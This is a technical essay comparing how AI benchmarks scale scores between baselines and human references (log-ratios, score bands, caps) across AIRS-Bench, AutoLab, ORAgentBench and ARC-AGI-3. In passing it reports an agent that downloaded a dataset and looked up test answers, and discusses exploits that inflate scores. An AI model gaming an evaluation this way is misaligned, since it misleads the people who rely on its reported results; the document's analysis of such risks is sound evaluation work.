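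A model with web access can score a ratio of 1 even against a genuine record by finding the published solution, though beating the record would require something new. Astra's average on the 30 records rose from 0.76 to 0.998 with tools that let it look up and adapt published constructions, but some of that rise may reflect better computation.

Records also change over time. In one family of problems, the goal is to count as far as possible from 1, giving each number one of eight colours, so that no two numbers of the same colour add up to a number of that colour. An older method reached 5,041. A construction from 2021 reached 5,286, or 1.049 times the older result. In 2026 another group reached 5,362, which Zhang uses as the current reference, so the 2021 construction would now score 0.986. Zhang keeps all references fixed within each version of the benchmark so that scores don't change in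 this way.

Zhang reports a separate measure, gap closed, for progress beyond the reference. When larger is better, the formula is

gap closed = max(0, ln(value / reference) / ln(bound / reference))

where "bound" is the proven bound and ln is the natural logarithm. The reference now sits at 0 and the bound at 1. For the strings of 64 symbols, the bound is about 3.7 × 10¹¹, or 19 million times the reference. Astra's ratio of 9 becomes a gap closed of 0.13, and the 27 of Opus 5.5 becomes 0.20. Each tripling of the number of strings adds the same amount, about 0.066, so one enormous ratio can no longer dominate the average.

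Zhang averages this measure over the 64 instances that have a proven bound. With tools, Opus 5.5 gets 0.075, Astra 0.063 and Luna 0.047. These values are low partly because some bounds are very loose. For 46 points in a square, the bound on the smallest triangle is 48 times the reference.

On the 30 published records, every model scores exactly zero for gap closed. The measure gives no credit for results at or below the reference, so Astra with tools, at 0.998 of the records, gets the same score as Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that averages 0.07.

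## Linear, ratio and logarithmic scales between the anchors

Zhang's gap closed measures the distance between its anchors in logarithms, while most of the other benchmarks so far use plain differences. The anchors fix only the two ends of the scale, so two graders can agree on the baseline and the human reference and still give the same solution very different scores.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, a human expert's version takes 10 and an agent's version takes 20. The speedup of a version is the original runtime divided by its own, so the expert's speedup is 10 and the agent's is 5. Six rules give the agent six different scores:

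| Rule | Calculation | Score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in runtime | (100 − 20) / (100 − 10) | 0.89 | What share of the expert's time saving did the agent achieve? |
| Log-ratio | log 5 / log 10 | 0.70 | What share of the expert's doublings in speed did the agent achieve? |
| Ratio | 10 / 20 | 0.50 | How fast is the agent's program compared with the expert's? |
| Linear in speedup | (5 − 1) / (10 − 1) | 0.44 | What share of the expert's gain in runs per hour did the agent achieve? |
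| Squared ratio | (10 / 20)² | 0.25 | How fast is it compared with the expert's, if falling short costs extra? |
| Pass or fail | 20 is more than 10 | 0 | Did the agent match the expert? |

Both linear rows use the ordinary normalised score. If the program runs once a night, the agent has saved 80 of the 90 seconds that the expert saved. If it runs around the clock, the original completes 36 runs an hour, the agent's version 180 and the expert's 360, so the agent has added 144 of the 324 hourly runs that the expert added. Switching from seconds to minutes changes neither score, but switching from seconds per run to runs per hour halves the agent's score. A benchmark's description therefore needs to specify the quantity in which its scoring is linear.

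The log-ratio avoids this problem because it gives the same score whether performance is measured as runtime or speed. The agent's speedup equals 2.32 doublings and the expert's equals 3.32, so the agent scores 2.32/3.32, or 0.70. The squared ratio is harder to connect to any practical quantity, though ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games, squares a ratio of this kind.

### When the curve changes the ranking

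The choice among these rules can also change which agent has the higher average score. Suppose a second task has the same anchors. Agent A takes 20 seconds on both tasks, and Agent B takes 10 seconds on one and 50 on the other.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in runtime | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Log-ratio | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Linear in speedup | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Squared ratio | 0.25 | 0.52 |
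| Pass or fail | 0 | 0.50 |

Agent A wins under the first two rules because they give a lot of credit for getting most of the way to the expert's result. The other four give much more credit for closing the remaining gap, so Agent B wins by matching the expert once.

Real benchmarks seem to show such reversals less often than this example might suggest. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which tests how efficient models' data-science code is, scored the same results with linear, logarithmic and rank-based formulas. The human reference solutions scored 91.9, 86.6 and 79.0, short of 100 because some models' programs were faster. But of 120 pairs of models, only two swapped places between the linear and logarithmic scores, and eight between the rank-based and logarithmic scores. The models that swapped were nearly tied.

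The curve matters more when an agent has a few very large speedups. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up whole applications, compared the share of runtime saved with the logarithm of the speedup. Speedups of 2, 4 and 8 save 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 of the runtime, while their base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3. Going from a speedup of 4 to 8 therefore adds 0.125 to the share of runtime saved and 1 to the logarithm. Ranking by uncapped log speedup moved the model Hy4-Preview into first place. The other changes in rank were all between agents within 2 percentage points of each other on the benchmark's own score.

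### Deriving the log-ratio

Dong and colleagues argue that the logarithm is more than a matter of taste. They derive it from two requirements on the score of a positive quantity such as runtime:

- **Units:** the score must not change when the unit does. It can then depend only on the ratio of the solution's value to the baseline's, which they call x.
- **Addition:** credit for successive improvements must add up. If one change improves the program by a factor x and the next by a factor y, the total improvement is xy, so the credit f must satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

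Setting y = 1 in the equation gives f(1) = 0, so an unchanged program scores zero. Setting y = x gives f(x²) = 2f(x), and repeating the step gives f(xⁿ) = n·f(x). Fourfold and eightfold speedups must therefore score two and three times as much as a twofold speedup.

To cover the factors in between, write x as eᵘ and y as eᵛ, and let g(u) stand for f(eᵘ). The requirement becomes g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v), which is Cauchy's functional equation. Its only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin, g(u) = ku. Since u = ln x, f(x) = k·ln x.

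The constant k is still free. Dong and colleagues set it separately for each task so that the reference scores 1, though other designers can choose differently, and the AutoLab benchmark uses a halved log scale. The result is

score = log(value / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

For runtimes, both logarithms are negative and the signs cancel.

The running example shows the effect of the addition requirement. The agent's fivefold speedup cut the program's runtime from 100 seconds to 20, and then doubling its speed would match the expert's 10. On the log scale, the fivefold speedup earns 0.70 and the doubling 0.30, in either order. On the scale linear in runtime, the fivefold speedup earns 0.89 if it comes first but 0.44 if it comes second, because the doubling would already have cut the runtime to 50 seconds.

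The same logarithm can also be used without a human reference. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) uses a model to search for faster ways of fitting equations to data, and scores each program by the base-2 logarithm of its speedup over the initial program. A score of 1 means the runtime halved, and −1 means it doubled. The agent in the running example would score 2.32 and the expert 3.32.

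Averaging these logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of the speedups. For example, speedups of 2 and 8 have base-2 logarithms of 1 and 3, which average 2 and so correspond to a speedup of 4. The ordinary average of the speedups is 5. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of code for high-performance computing, combines speedups this way. An unsolved task has no speedup, so the benchmark averages over solved tasks only and reports the success rate separately. An agent could therefore improve its speedup score by failing the tasks on which it would have gained little.

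### Do the premises hold?

The units requirement is hard to dispute, but it rules out very little, since the linear score and the plain ratio to the reference also meet it. The addition requirement singles out the logarithm, so the case for the log-ratio depends mostly on whether equal factors deserve equal credit.

Equal ratios plausibly deserve equal credit when improvements multiply, as they often do in programming. A better algorithm might make a program five times faster, and better use of memory might then double its speed. It seems odd to value the memory work differently depending on whether it came before or after the new algorithm.

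But equal factors aren't equally useful. Going from 100 seconds to 50 saves 50 seconds per run, while going from 2 seconds to 1 saves one. A company that runs the program a fixed number of times and pays by the second would want a score linear in runtime. Equal factors aren't equally difficult either. Cutting another 1% off the NanoGPT record probably takes far more work than cutting the first 1% off the runtime of untuned code, but the log scale gives both the same credit.

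So the addition requirement is a decision about what counts as equal progress. It's reasonable for a general benchmark, whose designers usually don't know how often anyone will run the program or how hard each step was. The log-ratio also agreed well with human ratings in tests on real contest runs.

Dong and colleagues' final score doesn't meet the requirement everywhere. Under the requirement, a program that becomes twice as slow should lose as many points as it would gain by becoming twice as fast, but they set all scores below the baseline to zero. Their cap of 3 also violates the requirement, and they present the cap as a convention rather than part of the derivation.

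The formula divides by the baseline, so it fails when the baseline is zero. Dong and colleagues set the baseline at a speedup of zero for AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, and used log₂(1 + speedup) instead. A program as fast as the reference solver scores 1, and one three times as fast scores 2. Adding 1 avoids the division but breaks the addition rule, because doubling the reference solver's speed adds 0.58 to the score and doubling it again adds 0.74.

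Metrics with no natural zero, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, pose a deeper problem because the ratio of two values depends on where the zero lies, as with the investment returns in OR-License. The units requirement then no longer leads to a function of the ratio, so the derivation can't start.

A log-ratio score depends on where the scale's zero lies, as one AI4AI-Bench task shows. The metric is an aesthetic score for generated images, and Chi and colleagues put an uninformative model at −12.76, the shipped algorithm at 5.84 and the optimum at 23.23. Claude Opus 5 reached 17.7 in one attempt. Its log-ratio score between the shipped algorithm and the optimum would be 0.80. Shifting the scale so that the uninformative model scored 0 would lower the log-ratio to 0.75, although the images would be the same. The linear score is 0.68 both times, because the shift cancels in the subtractions.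 Dong and colleagues therefore use the linear score for quantities with no natural zero, in which they include Kaggle metrics.

### Perplexity on two scales

Huai and colleagues use a linear scale on all 30 of their tasks, and Chi and colleagues use one on nine of their ten. The exception is a task on pruning, which means deleting some of a language model's weights to make it smaller. The metric is the pruned model's perplexity on a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the best possible value is 1, which means the model predicts every token with certainty.

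The shipped pruning algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4, and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, lowered it to 16.2 in one attempt. The share of the distance to the optimum that it closed depends on the scale:

| Scale | Shipped algorithm | GPT-5.6 Terra | Optimum | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53.4 | 16.2 | 1 | 37.2 / 52.4 = 71% |
| Natural logarithm of perplexity | 3.98 | 2.79 | 0 | 1.19 / 3.98 = 30% |

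Matching the shipped algorithm scores 0.1 on this benchmark, so the attempt scored 0.37. On the raw scale it would have scored 0.74. That change on one task in ten would have raised this configuration's average from 0.144 to about 0.181.

Perplexity is scored on a logarithmic scale because it is the exponential of cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each correct token. Cross-entropy is the quantity that training normally reduces. Another of the ten tasks already uses a log-likelihood as its metric, so taking the logarithm of perplexity puts the two on the same kind of scale. It also means a score doesn't depend on whether a research project reported perplexity or cross-entropy.

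The log-ratio formula also gives 30% when the baseline is 53.4 and the reference is 1, though the argument behind it is different. Chi and colleagues call 30% the correct figure, which is fair if cross-entropy is what matters. But 30% understates how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved, because no model can predict every word of a human text with certainty.

### AIRS-Bench and the distance to the optimum

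The derivation doesn't determine which positive quantity to use. Speed and runtime give the same log-ratio, but accuracy and error rate don't. When accuracy rises from 0.98 to 0.99, it grows by a factor of only 1.01, while the error rate halves.

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, chose the error. Their 20 tasks come from published machine-learning papers, and an agent has to write code that trains a model for each. They convert every result s to

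φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − optimum|

and then apply the linear formula to the converted values:

score = (φ(value) − φ(worst)) / (φ(record) − φ(worst))

Here "worst" is the worst result from any run of any agent, and "record" is the best published result that Lupidi and colleagues found. A run that fails to produce a valid result scores 0. For accuracy, φ counts the nines, so it is 1 at 0.9, 2 at 0.99 and 3 at 0.999. Each extra nine cuts the error to a tenth and earns the same credit. Lupidi and colleagues call this the "march of 9s", a phrase popularised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

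Suppose the worst run has an accuracy of 0.50 and the published record is 0.995. Then φ is 0.301 for the worst run and 2.301 for the record, a difference of exactly 2.

| Accuracy | Error | φ | AIRS-Bench score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (worst run) | 0.50 | 0.301 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.602 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.699 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.000 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
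| 0.995 (record) | 0.005 | 2.301 | 1 | 1 |

Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error, which adds 0.15 to the AIRS-Bench score but only 0.02 to the linear score. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 also halves the error, so it adds the same 0.15. The AIRS-Bench formula is the log-ratio of the errors, with the worst run as the baseline. Applied to the runtimes in the running example, with zero seconds as the optimum, it would again give the agent 0.70.

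Lupidi and colleagues also scored their 14 agents' runs with the linear formula. The five highest-scoring tasks on each scale averaged 0.39 on the log scale and 0.60 on the linear scale. The top five differ between the scales because the choice of scale also affects which tasks look easy. Predicting the spatial extent of a molecule's electrons was the easiest task on the linear scale, averaging 0.68, but the fifth easiest on the log scale, averaging 0.32. Classifying how two sentences relate ranked sixth on the linear scale and first on the log scale.

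The worst run has a large influence on both the linear and logarithmic scales. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer agent on the benchmark and reports scores out of 100. On a task of predicting molecules' free energy, the record is an error of 7.53. An older agent's best run had an error of 17.6, more than twice as large, but still scored 97. That score implies that the worst run had an error of roughly 10 trillion. If the worst error had been 100, the same result would have scored 67. The logarithmic scale reduces the effect of such a failure but doesn't remove it. On a linear scale, the older agent's run would have scored almost exactly 100.

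This also makes small gains in the average hard to interpret. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an agent a second model that picks which experiments to run, and its average score on AIRS-Bench rose from 0.684 to 0.729. A gain of 0.045 on a single task means the error is about 19% lower with the anchors in the table above, but about 3.6 times lower with the anchors of the free-energy task.

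At the optimum, the score is infinite, because the distance is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Hambardzumyan and colleagues got an infinite score on a task of answering questions about financial reports. In one of four runs, their agent downloaded the original dataset and looked up the test answers, which gave it an accuracy of 1. The mean score for the task is therefore infinite, although the average accuracy of the four runs, 0.67, is below the published record of 0.78.

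## Score bands and the mark given for human-level work

Most of the scales described so far use one formula from the baseline to the top. AI4AI-Bench instead uses a gentle slope below the shipped algorithm and a steeper one above it. Each stretch of the scale with its own slope is called a score band, and the bands meet at chosen values of the raw metric called breakpoints.

To build such a scale, a designer picks the breakpoints and gives each one a mark. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, the score follows a straight line:

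score = low mark + (high mark − low mark) × (value − low breakpoint) / (high breakpoint − low breakpoint)

The fraction at the end is the ordinary normalised score, with the two breakpoints as its anchors. The slope is the number of points gained per unit of the raw metric. If each band starts at the score where the one below it ends, the scale is continuous and a tiny improvement can't change the score much. If there is a jump between bands, timing noise can give two equally fast programs quite different scores.

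The bands share a fixed total, usually 100 points, so making one steeper leaves fewer points for the others. Designers have reason to put the steep bands where they most want to tell submissions apart, such as the range where most current models score. A shallow band at the top still gives some credit for exceptional results without letting them dominate the average.

### The poker task

In the FrontierCS poker task, a program plays two-player Texas Hold'em against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The opponent simulates 100 random deals and calls a bet if calling looks more profitable than folding. The raw metric is the program's average profit per hand, which Mang and colleagues convert to a score as follows:

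| Average profit per hand | Points per unit of profit | Score at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 11 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 11 to 14 | 14 | 82 |
| 14 to 20 | 3 | 100 |

The score jumps by a harmless 0.1 at a profit of 11, because three units at 13.3 points each come to 39.9 and the next band starts at 40. The important break is at a profit of 14, since raising the profit from 12 to 14 earns 28 points, while raising it from 14 to 20 earns only 18.

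Mang and colleagues give three results as scores, and the formula makes it possible to work back to the profits:

| | Score | Calculation | Profit per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 8 + 25/13.3 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 8 + 36/13.3 | 10.7 |
| Simple human strategy | 54 | 11 + 14/14 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 earned 82% of the human strategy's profit but only 46% of its score, nearly all because the scoring sets zero at a profit of 8. Above that level, GPT-5 earned 1.9 units and the human strategy earned 4, a ratio of 47%. The bands barely affect the comparison because their slopes, 13.3 and 14, are almost the same.

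However, the bands raise all three scores. On a single linear scale from 8 to 20 instead, GPT-5 would score 16, Gemini 23 and the human strategy 33.

The human strategy estimates the value of each action by simulation and bets everything when its chance of winning is above 75%. It earns 54, while the human reference in Treasure Packing earns 100. Mang and colleagues' human experts average 95.4 across the 107 contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averages 29.4 with one attempt per problem, which is 31% of the human average.

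Some scales have a large jump on purpose. In a FrontierCS security task, the program must produce an input that triggers a known flaw in a piece of software, and shorter inputs are better. An input that fails to trigger the flaw scores 0, and one that works scores

60 + 40 × 2^(−length / reference length)

Any input that triggers the flaw scores more than 60, and one as short as the reference scores 80. In one example, a human expert's program found an input of 79 bytes and GPT-5 found one of 577 bytes. If the reference were also 79 bytes long, the expert's input would score 80 and GPT-5's would score 60.3. Most of the credit is for triggering the flaw, whereas in Treasure Packing a valid but poor load scores zero.

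### What matching the reference earns

Plain clamping gives full marks for matching the reference, so designers who want to reward better solutions have to give the reference a lower mark. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) usually sets that mark at 0.5, and *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) does the same on its logarithmically scored tasks.

Other designers choose different marks. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) tests agents on problems where they can learn about a function only by trying inputs. Its reference algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried inputs from those of tried ones. On tasks with no known optimum, matching this algorithm earns 0.6, and better results earn scores that approach 1 without reaching it. *RSI-Bench*, which tests whether agents can improve AI methods, models and the software around them, has four anchors: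 a weak baseline at 0, a reference solution at 0.3, a state-of-the-art solution at 0.6 and an upper bound at 1.

| Scale | Result to match | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure Packing | improved contest-winning program | 1.0 |
| FrontierCS square packing | best human packing | 0.95 |
| FrontierCS security task | length of the reference input | 0.8 |
| *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* | Gaussian-process algorithm | 0.6 |
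| *RSI-Bench* | state-of-the-art solution | 0.6 |
| FrontierCS poker | simple human strategy | 0.54 |
| MLS-Bench | best human-designed method | 0.5 |
| ORAgentBench | reference plan, with a proven bound above it | 0.5 |
| AutoLab, log tasks | human-written solution | 0.5 |
| AI4AI-Bench | algorithm shipped with the repository | 0.1 |

A score of 0.5 therefore means something different on each benchmark. In Treasure Packing, a program that scores 0.5 has closed half the gap between the greedy program and the human one. On AutoLab's log tasks, it has equalled the human solution. On AI4AI-Bench, it has gone 44% of the way from the shipped algorithm to the optimum. The AI4AI-Bench scale has no human level, and Chi and colleagues write that their baseline "makes no claim about where human performance lies".

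A lower mark for the reference leaves more of the scale for distinguishing better solutions and less for distinguishing worse ones. The marks also determine how much each improvement adds to the score. For example, if a scale uses the four anchors of *RSI-Bench*, joined by straight lines, with accuracies of 50% for the baseline, 80% for the reference, 90% for the state of the art and 100% for the bound, each extra percentage point adds 0.01 in the lowest band, 0.03 in the middle one and 0.04 in the highest.

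### How ORAgentBench uses a proven bound

The 107 tasks in ORAgentBench are planning problems from areas such as transport, manufacturing and healthcare. An agent has 45 minutes to read a brief and several data files and write a program, which then has five minutes to produce a plan. A plan that breaks a hard rule gets zero. For the rest, Li and colleagues compute

quality = ½ × clamp(1 + improvement / width, 0, 2)

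Here "improvement" is how much better the plan is than the reference, and is negative if the plan is worse. The "width" is the distance from the reference to a proven bound. Suppose the reference plan costs 1,000 and no plan can cost less than 980, so the width is 20:

| Cost of the plan | Calculation | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 980 (proven bound) | ½ × (1 + 20/20) | 1 |
| 990 | ½ × (1 + 10/20) | 0.75 |
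| 1,000 (reference) | ½ × (1 + 0/20) | 0.5 |
| 1,004 | ½ × (1 − 4/20) | 0.4 |
| 1,020 | ½ × (1 − 20/20) | 0 |

This scale places zero as far below the reference as the bound is above it, instead of using a naive baseline, so the bound sets the slope on both sides. If the best available proof had ruled out only costs below 900, the width would be 100 and the plan costing 1,020 would score 0.4 instead of 0.

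When the reference is proven to be optimal, the width is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Li and colleagues then use two bands and measure the shortfall in units of the task's tolerance, the relative gap that the task accepts. Matching the reference earns 1, and a plan one tolerance worse earns 0.5. Beyond that, the score falls half as fast and reaches 0 at three tolerances. With a reference cost of 1,000 and a tolerance of 1%, plans costing 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 would score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

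A proof can therefore double the score of an unchanged plan. A plan costing 1,000 scores 0.5 while the proven lower bound is 980, and 1 once someone proves that 1,000 is the minimum. Until then, if 1,000 really is the minimum, no plan can score above 0.5.

When a task has no usable bound, Li and colleagues anchor the scale at the reference. They choose the slope for each task, using either the task's tolerance or the distance between the reference and a poor result, rather than deriving it from a mathematical limit. They still cap the score at 1.

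The reference solution is partly AI work. While building each task, Li and colleagues have an AI agent solve it, and human reviewers then check the reference solution.

A plan passes if its quality is above 0.4, which in the example means a cost below 1,004. The best system, GPT-5.4, passed 35.5% of the tasks. The test software also records a reward of (1 + 2 × quality) / 3 for valid plans and 0 for invalid ones. If there is a bound above the reference, a plan that matches the reference has a quality of 0.5, so it passes and gets a reward of 0.67.

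Average scores can also mislead because they include invalid submissions, which score zero. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.49 on the easy tasks, roughly the score for matching the references, but about a third of its submissions were invalid and the valid ones averaged about 0.74.

### AutoLab's two formulas

AutoLab has 36 tasks: 15 on speeding up system software, 10 puzzles, 7 on developing AI models and 4 on programs for graphics processors. Each starts from a working but deliberately poor baseline, which the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve. The reference is a human-written solution that the agent never sees.

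Xu and colleagues score 21 of the tasks, mostly those measured by runtime, on a log scale:

score = clamp(½ × log(baseline / value) / log(baseline / reference), 0, 1)

This version is for metrics where lower is better. The other 15 tasks use the linear formula with a clamp. Matching the reference earns 0.5 on the log scale and 1 on the linear scale.

Full marks on the log scale require the square of the reference's speedup. In one task, the baseline takes 750 milliseconds to compute attention, a central operation in language models, and the reference takes 100, a speedup of 7.5. Full marks therefore require a speedup of about 56, which means finishing in about 13 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6's best run took 18 milliseconds, which scores about 0.93.

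Squaring the reference's speedup makes full marks much harder to get on some tasks than on others. On a task that computes a Fourier transform of 32,768 numbers, the reference is 10,000 times faster than the baseline. Full marks would require a speedup of 100 million times over the baseline, or a runtime of a tenth of a microsecond, which is beyond any ordinary processor. The best run was roughly six times faster than the reference and scored 0.60. On a text-search task, the reference is only four times faster than the baseline, so a program four times faster than the reference gets full marks. Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00 on this task. Unlike ORAgentBench, this formula does not account for what is physically possible.

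Xu and colleagues also give zero to any submission on a log task that fails to beat the baseline. On most of these tasks, this minimum-improvement rule changes nothing, because an unchanged program scores zero anyway. Two puzzles require a larger improvement. In one, the agent writes a program to compress data, and an improvement of less than 5% scores zero. The baseline needs 5.0 bits per byte and the reference 3.8. The formula gives 0.09 at the 4.75-bit threshold, so the score jumps from 0 to 0.09 there. The other puzzle requires a 1% improvement, which produces a jump of about 0.02.

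Xu and colleagues ran 17 models three times on each task. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36. Of the 1,188 runs by the 11 main models, 302 scored zero. Some models ran out of time without submitting anything, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often stopped early. The software that connects the model to its tools also greatly affected scores. On the same 25 tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with one program and 0.64 with another.

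It is tempting to read 0.68 as about two-thirds of human performance. But the average combines 21 tasks on which the human solution scores 0.5 with others on which it usually scores 1. The per-task results show what each group contributes:

| | 21 log tasks | 15 linear tasks | All 36 tasks | All 36, with log scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
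| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The human solutions average 0.96 rather than 1 on the linear tasks because full marks on three of those tasks require a better result than the human one. In two of them, the goal is to build the smallest possible neural network, and only one with zero parameters would get full marks. The human solutions have 913 and 2,081 parameters, so they score 0.95 and 0.87. In the third, the agent must ruin an image classifier by changing as few bits as possible. The human solution changes 40 bits and scores 0.51, because full marks require changing only one.

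The human solutions would therefore average only 0.69, almost the same as Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 scored above 0.5 on 14 of the 21 log tasks, which means it beat the human solution on those, and it fell short on most of the linear tasks.

Doubling the log scores gives the human solution a score of 1 on those tasks too, and raises Opus 4.6's average from 0.68 to 1.03 with the same solutions. The new average still isn't a fraction of human performance, because a doubled log score of 1.2 doesn't mean a program is 20% faster than the human one.

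Doubling also moves GLM-5 just ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, because GLM-5 did better on the log tasks. Xu and colleagues report another measure, which doesn't depend on the mark given to the human solution because it uses only the order of the models on each task. They compare every pair of models on each task and calculate the share of comparisons each model wins, counting a tie as half a win. Opus 4.6 gets 0.93 on this measure, GLM-5 0.57 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro 0.53.

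## Upper caps and where the scale ends

The ceiling of a scale is the level of performance that earns full marks, and a cap keeps better performance from scoring higher. On AutoLab's log-scaled tasks, the ceiling is the square of the human speedup, and a program that exceeds it earns no extra marks.

Designers use caps mainly to protect the average from extreme results. The Endless Exam has no cap, and a single ratio of 27 added 39 points to Opus 5.5's overall score.

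A cap also limits how much a measurement error can raise a model's score. Graphics processors work in the background while the main program continues, so a timer that stops too early might report 0.01 milliseconds for a program that takes 20. If the human version takes 10 milliseconds, the ratio score should be 0.5 but comes out as 1,000. A cap of 1 reduces the error from 999.5 to 0.5, though the faulty result still gets full marks. The cap similarly reduces the gain from an exploit, which is a shortcut that raises the score without doing the intended work. Capped scores are easier to interpret than a score such as 2,700%.

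The obvious drawback of a cap is that better work above it gets no extra credit. A cap also lowers the average of an agent whose results vary. Scores of 0.9 and 1.1 on two tasks average 1.0 without a cap and 0.95 with a cap of 1, so an agent whose average matches the human reference gets less than full marks. ARC-AGI-3 ran into this problem and raised its cap.

### The two caps in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 turn-based games, each with several levels. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The raw metric is the number of actions a player takes to finish a level. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count because they don't change the game.

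When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the human reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and each level's score was capped at 1. On April 14, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the reference became the median player on each level and the cap rose to 1.15. The median covers only players who finished the level, and with an even number of finishers it is the slower of the middle two, so with four or five finishers the reference is the third-best result.

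ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the lowest possible action count, and players who made it lost a large part of their score because the reference was near the top of the field. Under the old cap, a player who beat the reference by a wide margin on all but one level still scored below 100%. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

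On the hardest levels, the new reference is the same as the old one, because the median of two or three finishers is the second-best result. Only 2 of the 14 people who played the game bp35 finished it, so the median on its last level is the second-best result out of 14. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers.

ARC Prize's documentation squares the ratio of action counts and then applies the cap:

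level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

Squaring makes inefficiency expensive, as the scores for a level with a human reference of 20 actions show:

| AI actions | Ratio | Squared | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 18 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 100.00 | 1.15 |

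The cap takes effect at a ratio of about 1.07, so saving two actions out of 20 is enough to reach it.

The formula printed in the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), caps the ratio before squaring it rather than after: min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)². This would let a level score up to 132.25%. But the paper's text and the documentation both give 115% as the maximum for a level, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

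The last row of the table is the paper's example of why a cap is necessary. A human needs 20 actions, and an AI system finds an exploit that takes two. Without a cap, the level would score 100. Later levels in a game have more weight, and the last level in the paper's five-level example has a weight of 5/15. On that level, the exploit would add 33 to the game's score and 0.61 to the average over the 55 games used to test leading models, so a model that scored almost nothing elsewhere would get 61%. With the cap, the exploit adds at most 0.7 percentage points.

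The second cap applies to the whole game and equals the weighted share of levels finished. An agent that finishes the first four of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%, however few actions it uses. A score above 1 on one level can make up for a weak score on another, but not for a level the agent never finished.

An agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels needs only 0.7 on the fifth for a game score of 100%, since (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.7)/15 = 1. It can therefore use about 19% more actions than the human reference on the fifth level, which is the hardest, and still score 100%. Under the old cap of 1, the same play would have scored 90%. Under the printed formula, the agent could use about two-thirds more actions than the human on the fifth level and still score 100%. ARC Prize writes that a score of 100% means an AI matched or beat the median human on every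 level, but that stopped being strictly true when the cap rose.

The scale also has a cut-off at the bottom. On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that finishes just in time scores (1/5)², or 0.04, so the cut-off lowers the score for a level by at most 0.04.

### From below 1% to the top of the scale

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.5%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

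ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and the results show how the scale behaves near its end:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | With preserved reasoning | Cost with preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the standard software, but with preserved reasoning all four scores are within 1.5 points of one another. The cost still fell by a tenth from medium to maximum effort, and ARC Prize attributes such savings to fewer actions. Astra therefore probably kept getting more efficient after its score had almost stopped rising.

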